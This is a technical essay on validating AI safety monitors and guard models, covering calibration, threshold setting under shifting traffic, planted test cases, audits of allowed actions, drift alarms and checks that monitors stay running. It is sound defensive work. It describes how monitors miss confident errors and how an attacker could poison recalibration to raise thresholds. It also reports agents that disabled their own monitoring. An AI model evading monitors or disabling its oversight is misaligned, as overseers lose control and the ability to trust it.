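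Bista and colleagues found a much milder failure in classifiers for phishing and spam. They calibrated three models on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a target of flagging 1% of legitimate email, and all three stayed below that on new email from the same mix of sources. They then tested the models on email from a different source than the one used for calibration. BERT, a small language model, flagged 2.1% of legitimate messages in the SpamAssassin collection when calibrated on email from the company Enron and 1.1% when calibrated on SpamAssassin email, so the change of source added about one percentage point. GPT-4o flagged 1.7% of legitimate Enron email when calibrated on SpamAssassin, and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 1% in both directions.

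Their results also show that a prompted language model's scores can be too coarse for setting a monitor's threshold precisely. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, so the operator could choose only a false-block rate of about 0.1% or one of about 1.5%. Meeting the 1% target required the 0.1% setting, which reduced the share of bad emails caught from 89% to 56%. Averaging three runs gave finer scores and raised that share to 73%, at three times the cost.

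When harmless traffic changes, the false-block rate of a conformal threshold can't exceed $\alpha + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the old and new harmless traffic in the probability of any set of cases. This limit isn't very reassuring. If 5% of harmless traffic switches to a new kind of task that the monitor always flags, a false-block rate of 1% rises to about 6%.

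The calibration cases may be unrepresentative from the start. Bista and colleagues warn that examples confirmed as legitimate aren't a random sample. For a gate, the worst case would be taking them only from actions the current monitor allowed. That excludes every harmless action it wrongly blocked, and these are the harmless actions with the highest scores. If the current false-block rate is 1%, recalibrating to 1% on allowed actions raises it to about 2%, and each repetition adds almost another percentage point. To avoid this, an operator needs to label a sample of blocked actions and add the harmless ones to the calibration set.

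### Real users, long inputs and unfamiliar tools

The largest of these experiments, *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), used four language models. It tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals to recognise jailbreaks, and a simpler detector based on unusual text. It set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. It then applied that threshold to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots.

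The MTK detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real prompts in one collection, depending on the model. On a second collection, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could push a rate to about 9%, but most of the rates were higher. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on 200 real prompts instead, its false-block rate was lower, so the kind of calibration prompt mattered more than the number.

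Recalibrating on real prompts solved the false-block problem but exposed a second problem. The table shows the results for a trained activation probe, with detection averaged over twelve kinds of attack.

| Monitored model | Real prompts wrongly flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, real-prompt threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
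| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The probe caught so many attacks at the first threshold partly because that threshold was much lower than intended. A buyer who read "95% detection at 5% false positives" would have got only one of those rates on real traffic. At a stricter false-positive target of 1%, none of the detectors that read internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

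The length of inputs can also change. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that training on long inputs would cost more than ten times as much. One earlier design, which weighted tokens by relevance, raised too many false alarms on long inputs. A longer input gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, just as a longer task does, so an operator could calibrate a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

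Kramár and colleagues tested the effect of a change in traffic by choosing thresholds on short prompts only, then measuring errors on long documents, conversations with several turns, and jailbreaks. This is a fairer test than choosing the threshold on a random part of the test data, which hides the problem by making the old and new cases exchangeable. Their new probe designs worked better on long inputs, but doing well on the other changes also required more varied training data. Jailbreaks and longer conversations remained only partly solved.

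Agents also get new tools. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on sessions that included tools absent from training. When fewer than about half of the tool calls used familiar tools, the detectors that had ranked best fell behind the others. One of them represented every unfamiliar tool with a single "unknown" input that was never used in training, so its effect on the score was arbitrary. Hiding tool names at random during training largely fixed this. An operator should therefore test a detector on sessions that use a tool left out of its training data before giving agents a new one.

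A monitor can still rank cases well on new traffic when its threshold is wrong for that traffic. AlignmentCheck, Meta's prompted monitor, performed best on a new benchmark without having been trained on it. It reached an AUROC of 0.930, while detectors trained on other data did no better than chance. But if 2% of sessions contained attacks, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false.

### Scores that overstate their certainty

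Some operators use a monitor's score as a probability, for instance to decide which cases a person should review. This works only if the scores are calibrated. Researchers usually check with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $N$ verdicts into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

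Here $n_b$ is the number of verdicts in bin $b$. If a monitor is 90% confident in 100 verdicts and 70 of them are right, that bin has a gap of 0.20.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured the ECE and log loss of thirteen guard models on seven datasets. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A wrong verdict scores 2.3 at 90% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%.

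| Guard model | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.258 | 0.63 |

LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own model, so its first place deserves some caution. Comparing Llama Guard 4 with Qwen3Guard is more useful. Llama Guard 4 has the lower ECE but more than three times the log loss, presumably because it assigned extremely high probabilities to some wrong answers. Its scores were worse probability estimates on these datasets than a constant 50%, which would have a log loss of 0.69.

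A monitor that ranks content well can still make confident mistakes. Qwen3Guard was slightly better than LLaDA-Guard at ranking unsafe content above safe content, yet it made substantially more errors with over 90% confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) also varied from 0.03 on one dataset to 0.27 on another, so a supplier's published figure may not hold on a customer's traffic.

Attacks that a monitor confidently scores as safe are hard to find after deployment. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector for hijacked agents that missed only 12 attacks in a test of 1,722 sessions, but the detector scored 11 of the 12 below 0.12. Sampling just under the threshold would not find many of these, nor would a cascade that sends only uncertain cases to the next stage. Most of the 11 corrupted just one or two steps of an otherwise normal session.

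One possible remedy is a second model that estimates whether each verdict is correct. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trained such models on twelve datasets and tested them on a thirteenth, rotating through all thirteen. The probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206 at best, but the ranking was more useful. The three guard models were wrong in roughly a third or more of cases, and keeping only the 38% to 52% of verdicts ranked most likely to be correct reduced the error rate to 15%. An operator could use the ranking to decide which verdicts to review first, but shouldn't use the average probability as an estimate of the monitor's accuracy.

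### Correcting for a new base rate

Calibrated scores also become wrong when the base rate changes, and in that case a simple correction may be enough. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the example of a content filter calibrated when 20% of posts were unsafe. The share later rises to 35%. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a post is unsafe equal the odds before anyone reads it, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the post. If the evidence means the same as before, only the first part changes:

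$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

Here $p$ is the score and $\pi$ is the share of unsafe posts. The method is called the log-odds correction because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. The prior odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.54, a factor of 2.15. A score of 0.50 has odds of 1, which become 2.15, so the corrected score is about 0.68. A score of 0.80 becomes about 0.90. Without the correction, the ECE in Roitman's example rises from 0.01 to 0.15.

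Operators of AI monitors will need to correct scores downward more often than upward. If a developer trained a monitor on data in which half the actions were harmful, and one action in 10,000 is harmful in use, a score of 0.99 corresponds to only about a 1% probability that the action is harmful.

The correction changes the probability of harm that a score represents, but not the monitor's error rates. If only the base rate has changed, a fixed threshold has the same miss rate and false-block rate as before, so an operator that set its threshold to meet a false-block target can keep it. An operator that blocks whenever the probability of harm exceeds 50% needs the correction. In Roitman's example, that operator should now block at an uncorrected score of about 0.32.

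All of this is valid only if the original scores were calibrated and if harmful and harmless cases still look as they did before. The second condition often fails. Roitman attributes the rise to a wave of new adversarial content, which probably doesn't resemble the old unsafe posts. If the filter gives the new posts a score of 0.10, the correction raises them only to 0.19, and it raises the scores of harmless posts too. A change in the harmless cases can do just as much damage. When Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of difficult harmless sessions, one detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

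An operator also has to know the new base rate, which Roitman suggests estimating by labelling 50 to 200 cases. If 35% of 200 random posts are unsafe, the true share is probably between 28% and 42%, so the corrected value of a 0.50 threshold could be between 0.61 and 0.74. When one action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 200 will almost certainly contain no harmful actions.

### What nobody can calibrate in an anomaly detector

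An anomaly detector learns from normal behaviour alone, so its false-alarm rate is easy to calibrate. The operator can follow the conformal steps with a fresh set of normal runs, and the guarantee holds under the same assumption. But the procedure involves no harmful runs, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the detector misses. Even with a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, that could be anywhere from none to all of them.

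Tehabsim and colleagues' results for MTK show how wide that range can be. MTK compares each prompt with stored examples of both harmless and malicious prompts, so it isn't a pure anomaly detector, but its last step is an anomaly detector that flags patterns unusual for harmless prompts. After recalibration on real users' prompts, its false-alarm rate was close to the 5% target on all four models. The table shows how often it caught one attack, which adds a specially chosen string of text to a harmful request.

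| Monitored model | False-alarm rate | AUROC for this attack | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 5.4% | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama-3 | 3.2% | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 4.8% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Vicuna | 4.2% | 0.850 | 2.6% |

Judged only by their false-alarm rates, these four versions look about equally good. The results were also unstable. On Llama-2, slightly lowering the threshold would have caught all of these attacks and raised false alarms to 7.6%. On Mistral, detection could range from 0% to 100% depending on which stored examples were randomly chosen.

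Adding examples of the attack to the stored set helped on some models and hurt on others. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven kinds of attack fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, average detection of the others fell from 47% to 10%, and the detector also got worse at detecting the added attack.

Measuring how often a monitor misses harmful runs requires examples of such runs, and few exist. *TrajAD* (2026) notes a lack of datasets that contrast normal agent runs with anomalous ones, and creates anomalies by altering normal runs. This is a reasonable start, but the resulting miss rate applies only to the alterations somebody thought of, not to the unforeseen attacks that anomaly detectors are meant to catch.

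The available tests have other gaps. According to Abbasi and colleagues' audit, the evaluation of Skynet, the graph-based detector, used different sources for its normal and anomalous runs. A detector could do well on that test by recognising the source. Another detector, Trajectory Guard, was tested on outside data that contained only anomalies, so that test could measure misses but not false alarms.

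Detectors that flag unfamiliar behaviour have particular trouble with new traffic. When an agent gets a new tool, its first legitimate uses will look anomalous. The operator can refit the detector on recent runs, but if those include attacks that nobody noticed, the detector will treat similar attacks as normal. Undetected attacks in the calibration set can also raise the threshold. With 2,000 calibration runs and a 1% target, the threshold is the twentieth-highest score. If 20 undetected attacks have the highest scores, the threshold is the lowest of those scores, and the detector will miss any later attack that doesn't score above it. An attacker who knows when the operator recalibrates could raise the threshold this way deliberately.

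An operator can still use an anomaly detector to raise alerts alongside a trained monitor. Whoever validates the detector should report its false-alarm rate on recent traffic and a separate detection rate for each kind of planted attack. They shouldn't average the detection rates into one overall rate, because it would depend mostly on which attacks the testers happened to include.

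## A validation plan for one monitor, with numbers

This plan illustrates a method and isn't a standard to copy, because the monitor, its costs and most of its numbers are invented. As in the earlier example of one million actions, the monitor misses 20% of harmful actions and blocks 0.5% of acceptable ones. Suppose a software company uses it to gate its own agents' actions, and it checks a million of them a month, of which 100 are harmful.

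### The purpose, the rules and the routes around the monitor

The company starts by writing down what the monitor is for. It blocks commands that destroy data, send data outside the company, or change systems the user didn't mention. Using it for anything else, such as approving payments, would require new tests.

The company also needs written rules for which actions count as harmful, including when the user's instructions don't specify what is allowed. For example, the rules could forbid an agent from deleting a colleague's files unless the user names those files. Two reviewers separately apply the rules to each test case. They see the full facts but not the monitor's score, and a third reviewer settles disagreements.

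The company then lists every route by which an agent can act. Some suppliers publish such a list for their own monitors. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the company's monitor can stop a conversation automatically only if the customer's software preserves context in certain ways. For other requests to the same interface it can only send alerts, and it doesn't cover a second interface, Chat Completions, at all. The invented company's list might look like this:

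| Route | Actions a month | What the monitor does | Reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 700,000 | Blocks | None needed |
| Calls to company services | 300,000 | Blocks | None needed |
| Edits to project files | 2,000,000 | Nothing | Version control can restore them; review in six months |
| Scheduled jobs that agents create | Unknown | Nothing | None on record |

The scheduled jobs are the urgent problem, because nobody knows how many there are or why the monitor doesn't check them. The company should stop agents from creating new ones until it has connected scheduled jobs to the monitor.

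### A threshold from two costs

Let $p$ be the probability that an action is harmful. Blocking the action is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so a block has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}$, where $C_{\text{block}}$ is the cost of a wrong block. Allowing the action has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, where $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{block}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

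*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version of this rule and notes that refusing a large card payment can be rational even when the payment is probably legitimate.

Suppose a wrong block costs $2, for two minutes of somebody's time, and an average miss costs $1,000. The company should then block any action with more than about a 0.2% chance of being harmful, or one in 501. That sounds extreme, but the monthly costs of the three thresholds in the earlier example support it:

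| Threshold | Wrong blocks | Misses | Cost of wrong blocks | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 20,000 | 10 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Middle | 5,000 | 20 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Higher | 500 | 40 | $1,000 | $40,000 | $41,000 |

Lowering the threshold from the highest to the middle setting adds about 4,520 blocks, of which 20 (0.44%) are correct. That is above the 0.2% needed to justify them. Lowering it again to the lowest setting adds about 15,000 blocks, of which only 10 (0.07%) are correct. The middle threshold is the best of the three as long as a miss is between about 225 and 1,500 times as bad as a wrong block.

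The cost of a miss is the least certain number in this calculation. If one miss in a thousand cost $5 million and the rest cost $1,000 each, the average would rise to about $6,000 and the threshold would fall to 0.03%. The estimate should also include harm to people outside the company, or the threshold will be too high.

Different kinds of action can have different thresholds. If a miss costs more than about $20,000, the threshold falls below 0.01%, the share of all checked actions that are harmful. The rule would then block an action even if the monitor's output gave no information about whether it was harmful. The company should require human approval by default for actions that dangerous, such as deleting a production database.

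### Why the rule needs calibrated scores

The rule compares a probability with a ratio of costs, so it works only if the monitor's score is a probability. If its developers trained it on data in which half the actions were harmful, a raw score of about 0.95 may mean only a 0.2% chance of harm once corrected for the new base rate. A company that set the raw threshold at 0.002 would block far too many actions. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which applies the same rule to planted documents in a search system, identifies the assumption that scores are probabilities as the one that fails when the base rate changes.

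*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured the losses from bad calibration in models that either act on a request automatically or pass it to a person. When a wrong action counted as much as ten reviews, the formula required 90% confidence before acting. With a well-calibrated model, this rule produced a loss equivalent to 0.248 reviews per request, close to the lowest possible 0.234. With a poorly calibrated one, the loss was 0.99, almost the same as the loss of 1 from sending every request to a person.

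A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides a score's log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled cases. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators and found all of them overconfident. The best constants ranged from 2.7, which would turn a score of 99% into about 85%, to 9, which would turn it into about 62%. Scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But half of Hu's test items were harmful, so an operator who copied the method would still have to correct for the real base rate.

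Temperature scaling also has trouble at extreme thresholds. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, it reduced the poorly calibrated model's cost only from 0.99 to 0.79. Choosing the threshold by trial on labelled data isn't always better. When a wrong action cost as much as 100 reviews, the trial was based on only a handful of errors. For one model, the resulting threshold cost 0.90 per request on new data, compared with 0.59 for the formula. The invented company has even more reason to be careful, because its ratio is 500 to 1.

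Some monitors offer no usable range of scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before it answers, and 99.8% of its scores are almost exactly zero or one. With false blocks limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

A practical compromise is to set the initial threshold with the formula, then check it by labelling the blocks that a small change in the threshold adds or removes. For this check, the scores must rank actions well but need not be true probabilities. If fewer than one in 501 of the extra blocks is correct, the threshold is too low.

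### Planted cases before launch

Before the monitor can block anything, the company runs it silently on live traffic and has reviewers label 10,000 acceptable actions. If the monitor would have blocked 50 of them, the 95% interval for the false-block rate runs from 0.37% to 0.66%.

Live traffic contains too few harmful actions to measure the monitor's miss rate, so validators build a pool of 2,000 planted harmful actions, aimed at dummy files and accounts, that the monitor's developers can't see. The validators draw 400 at random for the launch test. If the monitor misses 80, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 16% to 24%, provided the cases aren't rewordings of a few ideas. The company should decide before the test what it will accept, for instance a miss rate of at most 25% at the middle threshold. Gao recommends deciding what a monitor should detect, and whether to count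 by action or by task, before comparing thresholds.

Planted cases are only a partial remedy because people have to think them up, and the mix they choose may not match live traffic. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of plainly harmful commands and 50% of disguised ones. If three-quarters of the planted cases are plain, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the real rate is 30% if half the harmful actions in live traffic are disguised.

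Plain wording in planted requests is a particular danger because it can understate the monitor's miss rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that monitors tend to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm, and so do the models they protect. A blunt request therefore tests the monitor on something the agent would probably refuse anyway. The evidence comes from single requests in English, so the effect may differ for an agent's commands. A set made up entirely of ingenious attacks, on the other hand, would overstate the miss rate for ordinary accidents.

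*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) suggests grading such evidence by its source. Invented cases are useful for debugging, replays of recorded sessions are stronger evidence, and harmful actions that the monitored model generates itself are the strongest. The company could collect these by giving its own agent vague requests in a copy of its systems and adding any harmful actions it takes to the pool.

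### Auditing the allowed actions

Once the monitor is in use, reviewers can label every block, but the 20 misses are among about 995,000 allowed actions a month. Reviewers would have to read about 149,000 randomly chosen allowed actions to expect to find three misses. At two minutes each, that would take nearly 5,000 hours.

Suppose 15 of the 20 misses are among the 1% of allowed actions with the highest scores. Reviewers can find all 15 by reading those 9,950 actions, which takes about 330 hours. Banks use the same idea when they sample activity just below an alert threshold.

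The company still knows very little about the other 985,000 allowed actions. If reviewers read a random 5,000 of them and find nothing harmful, there could still be up to about 590 misses, by the rule of three. With the 15 known misses and the 80 correct blocks included, the miss rate could be between 16% and 88%. To lower the limit to 10 misses, reviewers would have to read a random sample of about 255,000 and find nothing harmful.

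Sampling actions by what they can do, as well as by their score, can lower the upper limit on the miss rate. Suppose only 40,000 of the 985,000 actions can delete data, send it outside or change a shared system. A random sample of 5,000 from that group with no misses is consistent with at most about 24 misses in the group, so the upper limit falls to about 33%. This depends on the other 945,000 being incapable of serious harm, which the company can check against the logs of the affected systems.

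Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) describe a more efficient way to sample in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They divide cases into groups, choose cases within each group using probabilities based on the model's score, and then weight each error by how unlikely the sample was to include it. On a private data set with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 3,200 chosen at random. The invented monitor's misses are about 200 times rarer than those errors, so the company shouldn't count on the same gain.

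The weighting also makes monthly estimates unreliable when misses are rare. A sample of 5,000 from 985,000 includes one action in 197, so each miss found counts as 197. If that group contains five misses, reviewers would find none of them in about 39 months out of 40 and estimate a total of 15. In the remaining month, they would probably find one and estimate 212. The estimates average the correct 20 over the long run, but no single month's estimate is close to it.

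*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar difficulty in practice. Its reviewers sampled both flagged and unflagged records to estimate how many flaws an automated scanner caught. They had trouble reaching their target of 100 confirmed flaws, and their estimates had wide intervals.

All of this assumes that reviewers recognise a harmful action when they see one. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and an auditor reading thousands of mostly harmless actions could become just as inattentive. The company should plant known harmful actions in the review queue. If reviewers catch 80% of these and also find 12 real misses, the queue probably contained about 15 real misses.

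### Comparing an old and a new monitor

When the developers propose a replacement monitor, the company runs it alongside the old one and has reviewers label the live actions on which the two disagree. The company also runs both monitors on the same planted cases.

Suppose the old monitor misses 80 of 400 planted cases and the new one misses 60. If the two were tested on separate sets of 400, a difference this large could easily be chance. If they were tested on the same set, the reviewers can count the cases whose result changed. Suppose the new monitor catches 30 that the old one missed and misses 10 that the old one caught. This is much stronger evidence that the new monitor is better. By McNemar's test, if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

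*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) used this test on AI auditors. Across 60 cases, naming the rule to check in one auditor's instructions fixed 34 missed violations and introduced two new misses. The study reported no precision figures for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether false accusations also increased. The study also had to collect one set of answers again because its software could have reused stored answers from a different setting. A company running two monitors in parallel should check that each verdict comes from the version it is testing.

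Parallel running can't show how agents respond to the new monitor's blocks, because those blocks never happen. An agent might find a safe alternative or keep trying until something gets through. After the parallel run, the company can let the new monitor make decisions on 5% of traffic before extending it to the rest.

### An alarm for slow drift

A monitor can get worse gradually without any single week looking unusual. A cumulative-sum alarm, which factories have long used to check production quality, can catch this by adding up small excesses over the expected level and going off when the total passes a set limit.

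Each week, the company draws 100 planted cases at random from the pool. The monitor normally misses 20 of them, and the company wants to know if that rises to 24 or more, so it uses the midpoint of 22 as a reference. If $x_t$ is the number of misses in week $t$, the running total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 22)$$

A good week reduces the total, but never below zero. The company investigates when the total exceeds 16.

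| Week | Misses out of 100 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | 1 |
| 3 | 25 | 4 |
| 4 | 28 | 10 |
| 5 | 26 | 14 |
| 6 | 27 | 19 (alarm) |

With these settings, an unchanged monitor would cause a false alarm roughly once every six years. The alarm would take about eight weeks on average to catch a rise in the miss rate to 24%, and three or four weeks to catch a rise to 28%. To have about as few false alarms, a rule that judged each week separately would need a limit of 32 misses, which none of the six weeks reached.

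Planted cases can show that a supplier has changed the model behind the monitor, but not that real traffic has changed, so the company can run a second alarm on the number of weekly blocks, which is normally about 1,200. Validators also need to add new attacks to the pool. This changes the expected number of misses, so they should measure the new number on the current monitor before restarting the planted-case alarm.

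### Checking that the monitor is running

These tests are useful only if the monitor is running. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during ordinary engineering work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The company now plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that monitoring is adequate, for each category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement (Zorz, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026).

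Once an hour, the invented company can send a test action, such as an attempt to delete a dummy file, through every route. It should check that the file still exists, not just that the monitor returned a block. According to OpenAI's documentation for its own monitor, a registered block doesn't confirm that the agent stopped, and an action may finish before the monitor flags it.

If the monitor fails just after a test, about 1,400 actions go unchecked before the next test. With a daily test, that would be about 33,000 actions, around three of them harmful. The company should also keep checking the monitor's verdicts against the affected systems' logs, since a test action could reach the monitor while other actions bypass it. The agents should not be able to edit the monitor's settings, its list of people to alert or the tests.

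### Triggers, and the person who can restrict the agent

The company decides in advance what each warning will lead to:

| Trigger | Immediate response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm on planted cases | Use the lower threshold | A recalibrated monitor passes a new held-out test |
| Weekly blocks more than 20% away from 1,200 | Label 200 recent blocks and 200 allowed actions with high scores | Reviewers find the cause |
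| New tool or new agent version | Keep it switched off | The monitor passes planted cases that use it |
| Two misses of the same kind in a month | Require human approval for that kind of action | The monitor catches new variations of it |
| Failed running check | Stop agents on that route | The test action is blocked again |

New tools need their own test partly because scores may not carry over to them. *UniGuard* (2026) found that an uncalibrated guard model's confidence was unstable when its input format changed, so a threshold chosen for one interface could be wrong for another.

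One named person, such as the head of security, should be able to restrict an agent without the product team's agreement. The product team can appeal, but the restriction stays in force until somebody decides the appeal. A deputy needs the same power at night and on holidays. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its earlier tests had missed, then built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

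The company has to be able to keep up the restriction. Requiring approval for all 40,000 consequential actions would take more than 1,300 hours a month, and tired reviewers would approve nearly everything. Requiring it only for deletions on shared servers might take a few hours.

### Cost and delay

A full audit every month would mean reading 9,950 high-scoring actions and 5,000 others. This would take about 500 hours and cost about $30,000, as much as all the monitor's errors combined. If the findings cut misses by a quarter, they would save $5,000 a month, so one audit would pay for itself in six months. At these prices, a monthly audit isn't worth the money, and one or two a year would be enough.

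If each miss cost $10,000 instead, the same improvement would save $50,000 a month and justify a monthly audit. The company should therefore put more effort into validation when a miss would do more harm, as bank supervisors recommend for bank models. For a monitor that only raises alerts about reversible actions, the company could run only a small planted test and the hourly running check, which software can do almost for free. For a monitor that guards customer data, it should also pay for the audits and require approval for the worst actions.

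If a new monitor would halve the number of misses, running it in parallel with the old one for a month lets through ten harmful actions that the new one would have stopped. The company can prevent most of these by blocking any action that either monitor would block during the trial. This adds wrong blocks, but it is worthwhile if more than one in 501 of the extra blocks is correct. A change that only makes the monitor stricter can go live the same way, but a change that lets through actions the old monitor would have blocked should wait for the full comparison.

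Sometimes a company needs a monitor before testing is finished, for example during an attack. The Federal Reserve and OCC accept in SR 26-2 that an urgent need may justify using a model before validation, if the bank tells those affected about the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on its use. For the invented company, that could mean switching on the untested monitor immediately but keeping the agents away from production systems until the monitor passes the planted cases.
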